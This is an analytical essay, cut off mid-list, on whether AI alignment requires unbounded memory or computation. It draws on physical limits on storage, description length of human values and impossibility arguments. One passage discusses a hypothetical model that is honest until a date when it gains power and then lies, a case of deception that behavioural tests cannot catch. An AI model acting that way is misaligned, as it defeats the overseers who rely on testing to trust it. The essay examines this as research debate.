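# Does AI alignment require unbounded memory or computation?

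## What does it mean to say that alignment needs infinite memory or computation?

AI alignment means making artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, or in accordance with human values. Most researchers treat it as an engineering problem that better training and testing can reduce. Some critics hold that it has no solution, and some of their arguments claim that it would require infinite memory or computation. The strongest simple version starts from the premise that human values apply to an endless variety of situations, and that a perfectly aligned system acts rightly in every one. The system must either store the right answer for each situation or work it out when the situation arises, and its makers must be able to confirm beforehand that it will act rightly. The argument concludes that perfect alignment is impossible because this would take infinite memory or computation,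 and the universe supplies only a finite amount of either.

The claim has no single standard source. Yao (2025) comes closest to making all of it in *The Alignment Trap*, where he argues that the requirements of an open world are infinite and do not fit into a finite model. He gives his barriers nicknames such as "Can't Store It" and "Can't Check It". The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that a language model can meet infinitely many situations, so no finite set of tests shows what it will do in the rest. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, call full alignment mathematically impossible for Turing-complete systems, which can run any program if they have enough memory. King's College London's summary of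 the published version, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, makes the narrower claim that alignment cannot be both perfect and guaranteed.

A popular essay, *AI Alignment is the 21st Century's Version of Perpetual Motion*, likens alignment to a machine that would need infinite energy to run forever. The comparison is loose, because the essay mainly argues that goodness develops through living a human life, which no set of numbers can reproduce. If that is right, infinite memory would not help, so the objection is not about how much memory or computation alignment needs.

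### Four demands in one claim

In this argument, "alignment" covers four tasks: specifying the values, choosing actions according to them, checking that the system does so, and ensuring that it continues to. A proof about one of these tasks doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

Specifying the values means fixing what the system should aim at, whether by a rule, a reward function, a trained model or a description that points to people's wishes. The limiting resource for this is memory, while choosing actions mainly takes computing time. Chess shows how much the two requirements can differ. Its rules fit on a page and settle exactly what counts as winning. Arvan, who uses chess to convey the scale of the problem, puts the number of possible moves between 10^111 and 10^123, more than the number of atoms in the universe. A player who wants the best possible move has to deal with those moves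 somehow, but nobody has to store them to define winning.

Arvan's main argument is about checking whether a model is aligned. He compares two rules that a model might have learned: tell humans the truth, or tell humans the truth until a certain date on which you gain power over them, and lie from then on. Everything the model does before that date fits both rules. If the argument is sound, behavioural tests alone cannot distinguish an honest system from one that will lie later. The argument does not show that an honest system is impossible, and the honest rule is the shorter of the two. In an essay on predicting AI systems, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that to know whether a system is aligned, one must already be able to predict what kinds of outcome it will work towards. This is also a claim about what we can know, so a system may be aligned even if nobody can prove it, but that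 does little to help the people who have to decide whether to switch it on.

Keeping a system aligned is a separate task because both the system and the world change. For this reason, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) treats AI safety as work that never finishes. In a forum exchange, *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, one respondent grants that permanent alignment is impossible in the limit, as anything permanent probably is, but adds that the failure could come long after the heat death of the universe. The requirement is infinite only if alignment must last for ever, rather than for as long as anyone needs it.

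### Intent alignment and value alignment

How much a system has to store depends on what kind of alignment is the goal. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a deliberately narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. Researchers now call this intent alignment. Value alignment is the more ambitious goal that the system act on a correct account of what is good.

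In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to get whatever its employer wants, even though it is wrong about what that is. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "what the employer wants". On the *de re* reading, the assistant would have to be pursuing the thing the employer actually wants, which is oranges. An assistant that is aligned in Christiano's sense may also misunderstand an instruction or miss a bad side effect, and knowing more would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

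The two targets require different amounts of memory. An assistant that aims to do what its employer wants needs a way to identify the employer, a way to ask questions, and some judgement about when a question is worth the interruption. It doesn't have to store most of the employer's preferences, because it can ask about them. A system that is to act rightly on its own account of the good has to store the content of that account, or at least the principles that generate it.

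Intent alignment still requires some ability. Christiano notes that if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with the person, it may make no sense to call it aligned at all. He also regards the phrase "what H wants", where H is the human operator, as even more problematic than "trying". The standard is also lenient, since a sincere assistant can cause a disaster by mistake. If its mistakes are large enough, an observer can hardly tell whether it is trying to help or pursuing a different goal. Defenders of the impossibility claim can fairly say that Christiano has changed the subject, since he states outright that aligned does not mean perfect. But then their argument does not count against intent alignment unless they also show that a sincere assistant's mistakes would be intolerable.

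### Terms from the theory of computation

Arguments on both sides borrow a handful of terms from computer science, where they have exact meanings.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Without end | The list of all whole numbers |
| Unbounded | Always finite, with no fixed upper limit | The length of a whole number: each has finitely many digits, and a longer one always exists |
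| Turing machine | An idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules and reads and writes on a tape that never runs out | A machine that multiplies numbers of any length, taking more tape for longer ones |
| Finite-state machine | A device with a fixed number of internal states, which moves from one to another as inputs arrive | A turnstile: a coin unlocks it, a push locks it again |
| Undecidable | Said of a yes-or-no question that no algorithm answers correctly in every case, however long it runs | The halting problem: will this program, on this input, ever stop? |
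| Intractable | Answerable in principle, at a cost that grows too fast with the size of the problem | Opening a sealed lock with 300 two-way switches by trying up to 2^300 settings |
| Worst case | The hardest instance of a problem | Looking for a name in an unsorted list and finding it last |

A Turing machine, the most powerful of the standard models of computation, has unbounded memory, but at any point in its run it has used only a finite amount. After a thousand steps, for example, it has written on at most a thousand squares of its tape. Any task that an algorithm completes therefore takes a finite amount of memory, and the useful question is how much. Real computers also have a fixed limit on their memory. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory is, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine, with about 2 to the power of 137 billion states in that memory alone.

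A proof that some question about alignment is undecidable shows that more memory would not settle it, because a Turing machine already has unlimited tape. Only an infinite list of ready-made answers would settle it, and no algorithm could produce that list. Such proofs also concern methods that must work for every program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that engineers build reliable calculators even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator. They do not think this reassurance extends easily to very intelligent systems, which can plausibly run arbitrary programs themselves.

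Worst-case results need similar care. Großmann accepts that restricted systems may still succeed, but defends such results as the right tool when someone asks for a general guarantee. Yao makes the stronger claim that a capable system with the wrong goal will search for edge cases, making every deployment a worst case. That is a strong point about a system that is already misaligned, but it gives no reason to expect a system with the right goal to search for its own failures. A human attacker might still search for them.

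### A robot with ten sensors

Suppose a household robot has ten yes-or-no sensors. One detects a person within reach, another detects smoke, and the other eight detect things like a wet floor or an open door. At each moment the robot either moves or stops. Ten sensors with two readings each give 2^10 = 1,024 possible situations, so a lookup table, which lists the right output for every possible input, needs 1,024 rows.

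Now suppose the owner wants the robot to stop if a person is within reach or there is smoke, and otherwise to move. That one-line rule gives the same behaviour as the whole table, stopping the robot in 768 of the situations and letting it move in the other 256. With twenty sensors the table grows to 1,048,576 rows, and with 300 it has more rows than the observable universe has atoms, but the rule is still one line long. A one-line rule can even handle infinitely many possible inputs, since "stop above 50 degrees" covers every temperature. So the amount of memory required is not the same as the number of situations.

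The robot example also answers the argument from endless situations, because it shows that even infinitely many situations would not mean the specification has to be infinite. A prompt is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so a model with a maximum input length can receive only a finite, though astronomical, number of prompts. Arvan's description of the possible prompts to a chatbot as uncountably many is therefore wrong, but this is a smaller mistake.

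The example depends on the owner's wishes having a pattern. There are 2^1,024 ways to fill in the table, and most have no pattern. Fewer than 2^1,000 programs are shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one table in 16 million has a description that short. Nearly all the others have no description much shorter than the table itself. A rule with some exceptions takes an intermediate amount of memory, which grows with the number of independent exceptions. Ten bits are enough to name one row, so twenty arbitrary exceptions add about 200 bits to the rule. Yao believes that real safety rules, such as statutes and cultural taboos, consist largely of such arbitrary material, but this is a claim about human values that counting situations cannot establish.

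Some failures have nothing to do with memory in either form. If a sleeping cat triggers none of the ten sensors, neither a table nor a rule will protect it. Großmann describes an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows, until a pathogen turns up that relies on a closely related interaction. The system could not have stored this fact in a larger memory, because nobody had discovered it yet.

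A system can also be checked without testing every case. Another participant in the forum exchange gives the example of the circuit that divides numbers inside a microprocessor. Nobody could try every pair of numbers in a lifetime. After a faulty divider led to a recall that cost Intel 475 million dollars in 1994, the company turned to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Division has an exact specification, though, and the same participant says a comparable method for superhuman AI would be much harder to achieve.

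### Perfect and adequate standards

Two numbers make the word "perfect" exact. The tolerance, written ε (epsilon), is the error that people are willing to accept, and the failure probability, written δ (delta), is the chance they accept of exceeding it. Yao measures error as the share of inputs, suitably weighted, on which a system acts unsafely. An adequate standard fixes small positive values in advance and requires that

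Pr(error > ε) ≤ δ.

Perfect alignment sets both numbers to zero. The small robot can meet even that standard, relative to its owner's rule, because a technician can run it through all 1,024 situations and watch. With 300 sensors, she has to sample. Suppose she chooses ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, and draws her test cases independently from the same mix of situations that the robot will meet at home. A robot that errs more than once in a thousand cases has less than a 1% chance of getting through 4,606 tests without a mistake. In general, she needs ln(1/δ)/ε tests, regardless of how many situations are possible. That number grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so for a tester who has to sample, the infinite requirement comes from demanding zero error. These tests would not catch Arvan's patient liar, who would pass every test drawn from before the date.

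Several authors doubt that a small ε is good enough. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a 99.9% score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Yao calculates that a system making a thousand decisions a second, with one catastrophic error per billion, would fail about every 11.6 days. Großmann adds that failures can spread when systems copy themselves. These are good reasons to set ε according to the number of decisions and the harm at stake. To expect no more than one failure in a century, Yao's system would need an ε of about 3 × 10^-13. Confirming that by sampling alone, at a thousand tests a second and with δ = 0.01, would take about 460 years. An adequate standard can therefore be finite and still take far too long to check by sampling. A commenter on *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* takes the impossibility of perfect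 alignment as a reason to develop weaker forms of it.

Yao argues that checking remains just as hard when a small positive error rate ε is tolerated. However, his theorem applies only when ε is smaller than the system's smallest possible nonzero error rate. If the ten-sensor robot meets all its situations equally often, a single wrong row is an error rate of 1/1,024. A tolerance below that permits no wrong rows, so it is equivalent to requiring perfection, whereas a tolerance of one in a hundred permits ten. Yao replies that the tolerances society will insist on, such as one in a billion, fall within the range his theorem covers for any sufficiently complex system. But by his own formula, that range shrinks as the system grows. With thirty equally informative sensors, one wrong row is already an error rate of less than one in a billion, so the theorem does not prove that checking to that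 tolerance is hard, though it may still be very hard.

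## What does a finite universe rule out, and what does it make possible?

The argument from endless situations relies on a premise from physics, that the universe supplies only a finite amount of memory and computation. Physicists have estimated both limits. Even a finite requirement can quickly exceed them, but a finite universe also limits what a system could ever have to deal with.

### How much matter can store and compute

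In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on the entropy of anything that fits inside a sphere. Entropy measures how many distinct states a thing could be in, so a limit on entropy is also a limit on memory. A sphere of radius R that contains a total energy E can store at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits.

Here c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. Mass counts as energy through E = mc², so one kilogram within a radius of one metre can store at most about 2.6 × 10^43 bits. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory stores 1.4 × 10^11 bits. The formula doesn't show how to build a better memory, and no known design comes close to the limit.

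Energy also limits computation. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The world uses roughly 6 × 10^20 joules a year, enough to erase about 2 × 10^41 bits at this limit. Real computers use far more energy per bit. The limit covers only erasure, so a machine that never discarded information could in theory avoid it, but its memory would eventually fill up.

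Energy also limits how fast a system can compute. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) elementary operations per second, which is about 5 × 10^50 for one kilogram of matter. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied such limits to the observable universe and concluded that it can have performed no more than 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since it began. If gravity can also store information, the number of bits rises to about 10^120.

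Human computing is tiny by comparison. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* (about 2007) puts the total for all man-made computers at about 10^30 operations. Public estimates for the largest AI training runs of 2025 were several times 10^26. A run a thousand times larger would still be about 90 powers of ten below Lloyd's figure.

The largest limit of all comes from the expansion of the universe, which is accelerating. Some galaxies are so far away that the light they emit today will never reach us, and cosmologists call the boundary of the region that can still send us signals the cosmic event horizon. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, put it at 16.68 billion light years. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking had shown in 1977 that such a horizon has an entropy in proportion to its area A:

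S = kc³A / (4Għ),

where G is the gravitational constant. With current measurements, Profumo and colleagues get 2.99 × 10^122 in units of k, or about 4.3 × 10^122 bits.

That number is an upper limit, and nobody could use the horizon to store data. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) earlier estimated the entropy of the horizon at 2.6 × 10^122, but that of everything inside it, including black holes, at only 1.2 × 10^103. The horizon also has a temperature of about 2 × 10^-30 kelvin, so erasing a bit would always take some energy, however far the rest of the universe cooled.

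### A table with 400 inputs

A lookup table over 400 yes-or-no inputs has 2^400 rows, or about 2.6 × 10^120. If each row stores one bit, such as "move" or "stop", the physical limit on how many bits each store can hold determines the largest complete table it could hold.

| Store | Capacity in bits | Largest complete table |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop's 16 gigabytes of working memory | 1.4 × 10^11 | 37 inputs |
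| One kilogram within a radius of one metre, at Bekenstein's limit | 2.6 × 10^43 | 144 inputs |
| All matter in the observable universe, by Lloyd's estimate | 10^90 | about 298 inputs |
| The same with gravity included | 10^120 | about 398 inputs |
| The cosmic event horizon, by the estimate of Profumo and colleagues | 4.3 × 10^122 | 407 inputs |

Four hundred bits can hold only a black-and-white picture twenty pixels square, or fifty characters of text in the usual eight-bit code. Yet by Lloyd's count, the universe could not have performed enough operations so far to visit every row of the table once. Overwriting one bit per row at room temperature would take at least 7 × 10^99 joules, while converting all the ordinary matter in the observable universe into energy would yield roughly 10^70 joules.

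Better technology hardly changes this, because each new input doubles the table. A memory a thousand times larger would make room for about ten more inputs. Critics who say that no machine can store an answer for every situation are right about any realistic system, because even a finite table can be too large to store. But the calculation rules out only the table, not a short rule like the one the household robot's owner used.

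### Is the universe finite?

Nobody has established that the universe is finite, and current observations are compatible with infinite space. The argument depends only on the region we can affect being finite. The observable universe, from which light has had time to reach us, has a radius of about 46 billion light years. A signal that leaves Earth today will never reach anything that is now beyond the cosmic event horizon, which is much closer. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that regions beyond our reach are irrelevant to decisions because we cannot affect them.

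Even this weaker claim is conditional. Profumo and colleagues assume that a true cosmological constant drives the acceleration, meaning that the energy of empty space stays the same into the far future. They note that if it decayed, the horizon might not exist or might become infinitely large. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) concludes that horizon entropy is not a robust limit over times far longer than 10^100 years in universes without an event horizon, where the limit on entropy keeps growing slowly and never settles. In 2024 and 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a galaxy survey in Arizona, reported hints that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, weakens with time, but the statistical evidence fell short of a discovery.

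The limit also depends on which formula is used. *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) applies several bounds to the expanding region that now makes up the observable universe. Bekenstein's bound and the holographic bound, which depends on surface area, grow without limit as the region expands. A third, by the physicist Raphael Bousso, levels off at around 10^123.

*Biocosmology* (2022) uses Boltzmann's formula to convert entropy into a number of possible states. Under this formula, the number of configurations is e raised to the power of the entropy, which gives exp(10^124) for the observable universe. Most physicists would regard this as a reasonable reading of horizon entropy, but confirming it would require a tested theory of quantum gravity, which they do not yet have.

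Sandberg and Manheim consider the general worry that today's physics will turn out to be wrong, as many successful theories have before. They admit they cannot refute it, but reply that new theories usually extend old ones and that the big revolutions have tended to tighten limits. Relativity, for instance, allows fewer kinds of motion than Newton's mechanics did. This is a fair reason to expect some limit to survive, though we can't tell from it which one. Sandberg and Manheim think it reasonable to leave a very small probability that physics allows infinities.

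For most purposes, alignment does not depend on whether the universe is finite. The question matters only if a system must stay aligned for ever. Suppose a system receives a billion bits of sensor data every second and runs for a century. It will take in about 3 × 10^18 bits, so the number of different input histories it could receive is at most 2 to that power. That number is enormous, but it would be finite even in an infinite universe with no horizon. If two situations produce exactly the same data, the difference between them cannot affect the system's behaviour.

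### The same limits apply to people

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and would fit in a sphere with a radius of 7 centimetres. By Bekenstein's formula, it can hold no more than about 2.5 × 10^42 bits, and its real capacity must be far lower. So if acting on human values took infinite memory, no person or institution would ever have done it, since institutions consist of people and their records.

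It is probably true that nobody has ever been perfectly aligned with anybody else, so the argument from infinite memory gives no reason to treat machines differently from the people we already trust with power. A very powerful machine would do more damage with the same imperfections, which is a serious concern, but it doesn't depend on the limits of memory.

Another way to defend the infinite requirement is to say that human values themselves contain something infinite. Many people feel that no number of bananas could make up for a human life, so perhaps a life has infinite value. Sandberg and Manheim argue that in a finite universe even this attitude fits into ordinary numbers. Suppose someone would never give up one unit of good A for any amount of B, or one unit of B for any amount of C, and suppose the universe has room for at most M units of each. Let a unit of C score 1 point, a unit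 of B score M + 1, and a unit of A score (M + 1)². One unit of A then outweighs all the B and C that could ever exist. With M = 10, a unit of A scores 121, while ten units each of B and C score 120 together. (Sandberg and Manheim's own formula gives A a weight of M² + 1, which is slightly too low, because it would score only 101 in this case.)

They conclude more broadly that all value relevant to our decisions is finite. They assume that values are either objective features of the physical world or exist only so far as physical brains can conceive of them. If the accessible universe has finitely many possible states, the best is only a finite number of steps above the worst. However, they overestimate the Milky Way's storage capacity at 10^134 bits, which is more than the horizon limit for the whole region we can reach. You get their figure by allowing 10^66 bits for each of the galaxy's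 10^68 cubic centimetres, but the limit on a large region grows with its surface area, not its volume. For a sphere 100,000 light years across, the area formula gives about 4 × 10^111 bits. The correction doesn't affect their argument, which only requires the number to be finite.

Finite values can still be complex. A ranking of finitely many states could have as little pattern as most of the robot's possible tables, and writing it down would then take more memory than the universe has.

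### An argument that aligned superintelligence is possible

If a finite world presents only finitely many situations, then the list of right answers is finite too. In 2024 a defender of alignment used this observation in an attempted proof, published online, that an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) is possible in principle. The proof is non-constructive, meaning it aims to show that something exists without showing how to make it. It runs roughly as follows.

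1. People can deliberately bring about a state of the world only if some list of instructions leads to it. The author caps the length of that list at one bit for every neuron in all the human brains on Earth, or roughly 7 × 10^20 bits. Only finitely many lists are that short, so there are only finitely many such states.
2. If people can rank these states from worse to better, at least one of them is as good as any other.
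3. Some table gives, for every input that a machine could receive, the output that helps to bring that best state about.
4. The table is finite, so a finite circuit of logic gates can compute it.
5. A computation that achieves the best possible outcome deserves to be called a superintelligence, and because the outcome is the best one it is also aligned. An aligned superintelligence is therefore possible.

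Finiteness matters most in the second step. With infinitely many options, there may always be a better one, just as there is always a larger whole number. This cannot happen with finitely many options. If the owner of the ten-sensor robot can rank all its possible tables, one must rank highest, or several must tie for first.

A finite set of options doesn't guarantee a best one if the ranking contains a cycle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no best option among the three. One respondent doubted for this reason that human preferences, which are often incoherent, determine a best state. The author answered that this is a problem with the preferences, while alignment only means turning a ranking into actions. This division is legitimate, but the proof then doesn't cover people whose preferences conflict. Options that a person can't compare are less of a problem, because a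 finite set without cycles still contains at least one option that nothing else beats.

### A function that nothing can compute

The most technical reply is that having a table for a function doesn't guarantee that a machine can compute it. Suppose a region of space can be in N different states. There are 2^N functions that assign "yes" or "no" to each state, and 2^N is always larger than N. If every machine has to be a physical state of the region, there are at most N machines, so some of the functions have no machine that computes them.

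Under the horizon limit, this happens with only 408 yes-or-no inputs. The region inside the horizon can be in about 2 to the power of 4.3 × 10^122 states. A table with 408 inputs has 6.6 × 10^122 rows, so there are 2 to the power of 6.6 × 10^122 different tables of that size, which is more than the number of states. Most functions of 408 inputs therefore cannot be physically represented, either as a table or as a compressed program.

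The author replied that the proof was only meant to show that the right function exists. The critic answered that if nothing can ever implement that function, or another that would work as well, aligned superintelligence is impossible in the sense people care about. I think the critic is right, because we need a further reason, beyond the proof, to believe that the function we want is among the few that can be implemented.

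People may supply that reason. If a group of people could bring about a good outcome, their brains, which are physical objects, already carry out the computation it takes. A companion argument by the same author assumes that for every human there could be a machine whose outputs no test using up to 10^35 operations could distinguish from that person's. Suppose these machines replaced the people who run the world, one at a time, starting at the top. If the world turned out detectably different after some replacement, that difference would itself be a test that exposed the machine, which contradicts the assumption. So the world run by machines would turn out just as it would have if people had run it. The same steps work for the best possible team of up to ten billion people.

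This version sets a rough upper limit on memory. By Bekenstein's formula, ten billion brains can hold at most about 2.5 × 10^52 bits, so if the assumption holds, matching the best human team should take no more than roughly that amount. The limit is enormous but finite, and the memory actually needed is presumably far smaller.

The replacement argument has a gap, because differences too small to detect can add up. If each replacement could shift the odds of some outcome by one part in a billion undetected, eight billion replacements could change the outcome completely. The copies would have to be accurate enough to keep the total error small. Matching human government is also a modest standard, since an exact copy would repeat its mistakes.

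### A superintelligence by definition

Step five calls a computation a superintelligence because of what it achieves. One critic parodied this by supposing that some method reaches the best possible outcome, calling that method "a superintelligence", and concluding that a superintelligence can produce the best possible outcome. The same argument would work equally well for any political ideology. People who think aligned superintelligence is impossible mean a system more intelligent than any human, and they may believe that the best futures contain no such system. If so, the winning table might belong to a machine that does almost nothing.

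The author answered that a system better than humans at every task must also be better at holding back when it should. Another participant, who had objected to much of the proof, found this persuasive. If "aligned" only means that the system doesn't make things notably worse, a very capable system could meet the standard by not acting. A theorem ruling out this kind of alignment looks unlikely, but few people would pay to build a superintelligence that does nothing.

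The definition can be repaired by considering only tables that pass a demanding test of ability, such as solving a fixed list of problems that no human can solve. If any table passes, only finitely many can, so at least one of them is capable by an independent standard and at least as good as any other capable system. Even that system may be a disaster if every sufficiently capable system is dangerous, and the two sides disagree about whether that is the case.

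### A process that has to last

People want the world to keep going well, not just to reach one excellent state and stop there, so a critic objected that the proof deals only with an end state. The author replied that the same steps apply to processes. This is correct for any fixed period, because a finite number of states over a finite number of moments allows only finitely many histories, and a ranking of those has a top.

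For a process that never ends, a standard result about games on finite graphs shows that unlimited memory doesn't help guarantee safety in one important case. Suppose the world has N states, people have forbidden some of them, and the machine can always see which state it is in. We can cross off the forbidden states, then cross off every state in which each available action could lead to a crossed-off state, and repeat that second step until nothing changes, which takes at most N rounds. If the present state survives, a table with one row per state is enough to keep the machine out of the forbidden states forever. Otherwise, no strategy can guarantee this, even with infinite memory.

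The idealized setting requires the machine to observe the whole state of the world. It can't do that with a table, because the machine is part of the world. A table with r rows of one bit each can itself be in 2^r states, which is more than r, so no table has a row for every state of a world that contains it. A real system must work from a coarser description and will sometimes treat different situations alike. Another critic noted that running the machine also affects the world, through the heat it gives off and the time it takes. The author replied that the proof concerned a mathematical object, and that a good approximation would take less time and give off less heat than a team of human advisers. The claim about the approximation is plausible, but it is not part of the proof.

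### Existing and being found

Together, the replies imply that if machines can do what human brains do accurately enough, then some finite machine could serve human values about as well as the best team of people. This is enough to defeat the claim that alignment to a human standard needs infinite memory. It does not show that a machine far more capable than people would be safe.

It also doesn't help anyone find the right machine. The ten-sensor robot already has about 1.8 × 10^308 possible tables, so trying them one by one would take far more than Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations for the universe. Its owner can avoid the search if she can judge each situation separately, because she then has only 1,024 decisions to make. That shortcut fails when the right action in one situation depends on what the robot will do in others, as it does in most long plans. One respondent expected a superintelligence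 to produce plans that people could not check exhaustively in practice, and a proof that a good plan exists would not help them recognise it.

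## How much memory does it take to specify human values?

The memory needed to specify human values depends on how much pattern they have, because a short rule may generate all the right answers even when a list of them, though finite, would be too long for the universe to store. Computer scientists measure this by description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given object.

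### Short programs with endless output

A program of a few hundred characters can print the digits of π for as long as it runs. The digits never end and never start to repeat, yet their description length is at most a few thousand bits.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. A certain Turing machine with six states and two symbols writes 4.640 × 10^1439 ones on its tape and then halts. No memory inside the cosmic event horizon could hold that output, but the machine's rule table has only 12 entries with 28 options each, so it fits into 58 bits. Yudkowsky similarly thinks of a person's morality as a compact specification that generates judgements, rather than a list of every judgement the person would make.

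Description length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that someone could design a language in which any one chosen object has the description "0". An object's description lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but there is no limit on how large that constant can be. A figure in bits is therefore informative only for an ordinary programming language that wasn't designed to make a particular description short.

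No algorithm can compute the length of every object's shortest description. A program that produces an object gives an upper bound on that length, but it is usually impossible to prove that no shorter program exists. The available estimates for human values are therefore upper bounds.

### Do human values have a short description?

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gets no further chance to learn from humans once its makers finish it. He claims that its preferences would need a large description length for it to act even adequately.

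Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things many cultures value for their own sake. It includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that anyone could encode it in a page of Python. He argues that shortening the list by treating some items as means to others, such as freedom as a means to happiness, works only while the agent is weak. A very powerful machine that pursued only happiness would fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness and leave no freedom.

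Yudkowsky also imagines someone explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a convincing simulation. Each correction adds something that the earlier ones did not imply. He thinks factual reasoning is different because two principles account for much of it, preferring simple hypotheses and preferring those that fit the evidence. He expects no similarly small set of principles for values, so a system that has learned the right answers to some moral problems may fail on an unfamiliar one.

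His more general argument is that most strings of bytes, like most of the ten-sensor robot's possible tables, have no description much shorter than themselves, so he expects attempts to reduce human values to a simple principle to fail. But this counting argument applies to strings picked at random, whereas evolution and culture produced human values and may have left a lot of pattern in them. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can establish his thesis definitively without a settled account of what makes things valuable. Frankena's list is better evidence than the counting argument, but it mainly supports the modest claim that no single principle captures human values.

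Even if Yudkowsky is right that a description of human values is not short, it is still finite. In one illustration, he supposes that an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, about half a page of text. A description could be far too long for anyone to write by hand and still take up a tiny part of a memory chip. A separate thesis, about accuracy rather than length, is that small errors in the description ruin the result. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this to getting one digit of a phone number wrong.

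One commenter on Yudkowsky's article doubts that the length of a description of human values matters much for policy. The commenter argues that even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would not be ready to commit irrevocably to one exact definition of that goal. This seems right, so a short description would not remove the need for a system that people can correct.

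### Upper bounds from genes and brains

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so takes 2 bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory could hold twenty copies. People's innate values must have developed from this information, so it seems that specifying them cannot take more than 775 megabytes. It probably takes much less, since the genome also specifies the rest of the body.

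This bound assumes an unusual programming language, one in which a genome alone is enough to specify a person. A genome produces a person only with a living cell, a womb and a society that brings up the child, so a complete description would have to include these or refer to them. Two children with the same genes can grow up with different religions and different ideas of honour, so the genome cannot contain those differences. An engineer who had the genome also wouldn't know what to aim an AI at, because the genome describes how to build a person without marking which parts of the result are values.

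A brain does include what its owner has learned. An adult brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from rat tissue that the size of a synapse can encode about 4.7 bits, which gives a human brain a capacity of 59 to 590 terabytes. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist of the erasure limit) used tests of how much people retain to estimate that a person accumulates about a billion bits over a lifetime, or 125 megabytes. His figure is so much lower because it is based on what people demonstrably remember rather than on what their synapses could hold.

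| Object | Estimated size | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human genome | 775 megabytes | The inherited basis of values | Culture, upbringing, and the cell that reads the genome |
| What one person remembers, by Landauer's estimate | 125 megabytes | Whatever memory tests can detect | Skills, habits, emotional reactions |
| The synapses of one brain | 59 to 590 terabytes | Nearly everything the person has learned | The body, chemical signals, other people |

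If the synapses hold everything that matters, a few hundred terabytes are enough to reproduce one person's judgements, including those about situations the person has never faced. Ten billion such brains would take at most 4.7 × 10^25 bits, which is smaller than the physical limit for the same brains by a factor of about 10^27. A joint description should be much shorter, because people share languages, institutions and most of their genes. These figures do not show that anyone's judgements are correct or that anybody could read them out of a brain, and they do not cover what it would take for people to agree.

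### Yao's case for infinite requirements

Yao starts by arguing that engineers use machine learning because nobody can list all the rules of safe behaviour, but that the examples needed to make a system safe could come only from such a list. He calls this the Enumeration Paradox. The second claim is too strong, because people can recognise a cat or an act of cruelty without being able to state the rule they use, and a learner can pick up a rule from examples that cover only a small part of the cases. It does hold for exceptions that follow no pattern, because a learner can't infer them from other examples.

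His storage argument is that such exceptions, in statutes and taboos, contain more detail than any feasible network could memorise without losing its other abilities. He gives no figure for either quantity in his proof sketch, but a rough check is possible. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers set during training). At that rate, a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, could memorise about 1.5 × 10^12 bits.

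US federal regulations contain roughly 100 million words. At six characters a word and two bits a character, that is 1.2 × 10^9 bits, less than a thousandth of the model's capacity. Unwritten customs may well take up more space than written law, but each community's customs fit in its members' brains. A system can also look up a rule it has not memorised, as lawyers do.

Yao's most striking theorem states that safe policies have measure zero. Measure extends the ideas of length, area and volume to spaces of any dimension. A line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area, so an infinitely sharp dart thrown at random would almost certainly miss it. A network with n parameters corresponds to a point in n-dimensional space, and Yao argues that the safe networks have zero volume there. In outline:

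1. Give each network a safety margin M, the smallest distance between any input and the boundary at which its behaviour turns unsafe. Count a network as robustly safe if M is at least ε. (Here ε is a required margin, not a tolerated rate of error.)
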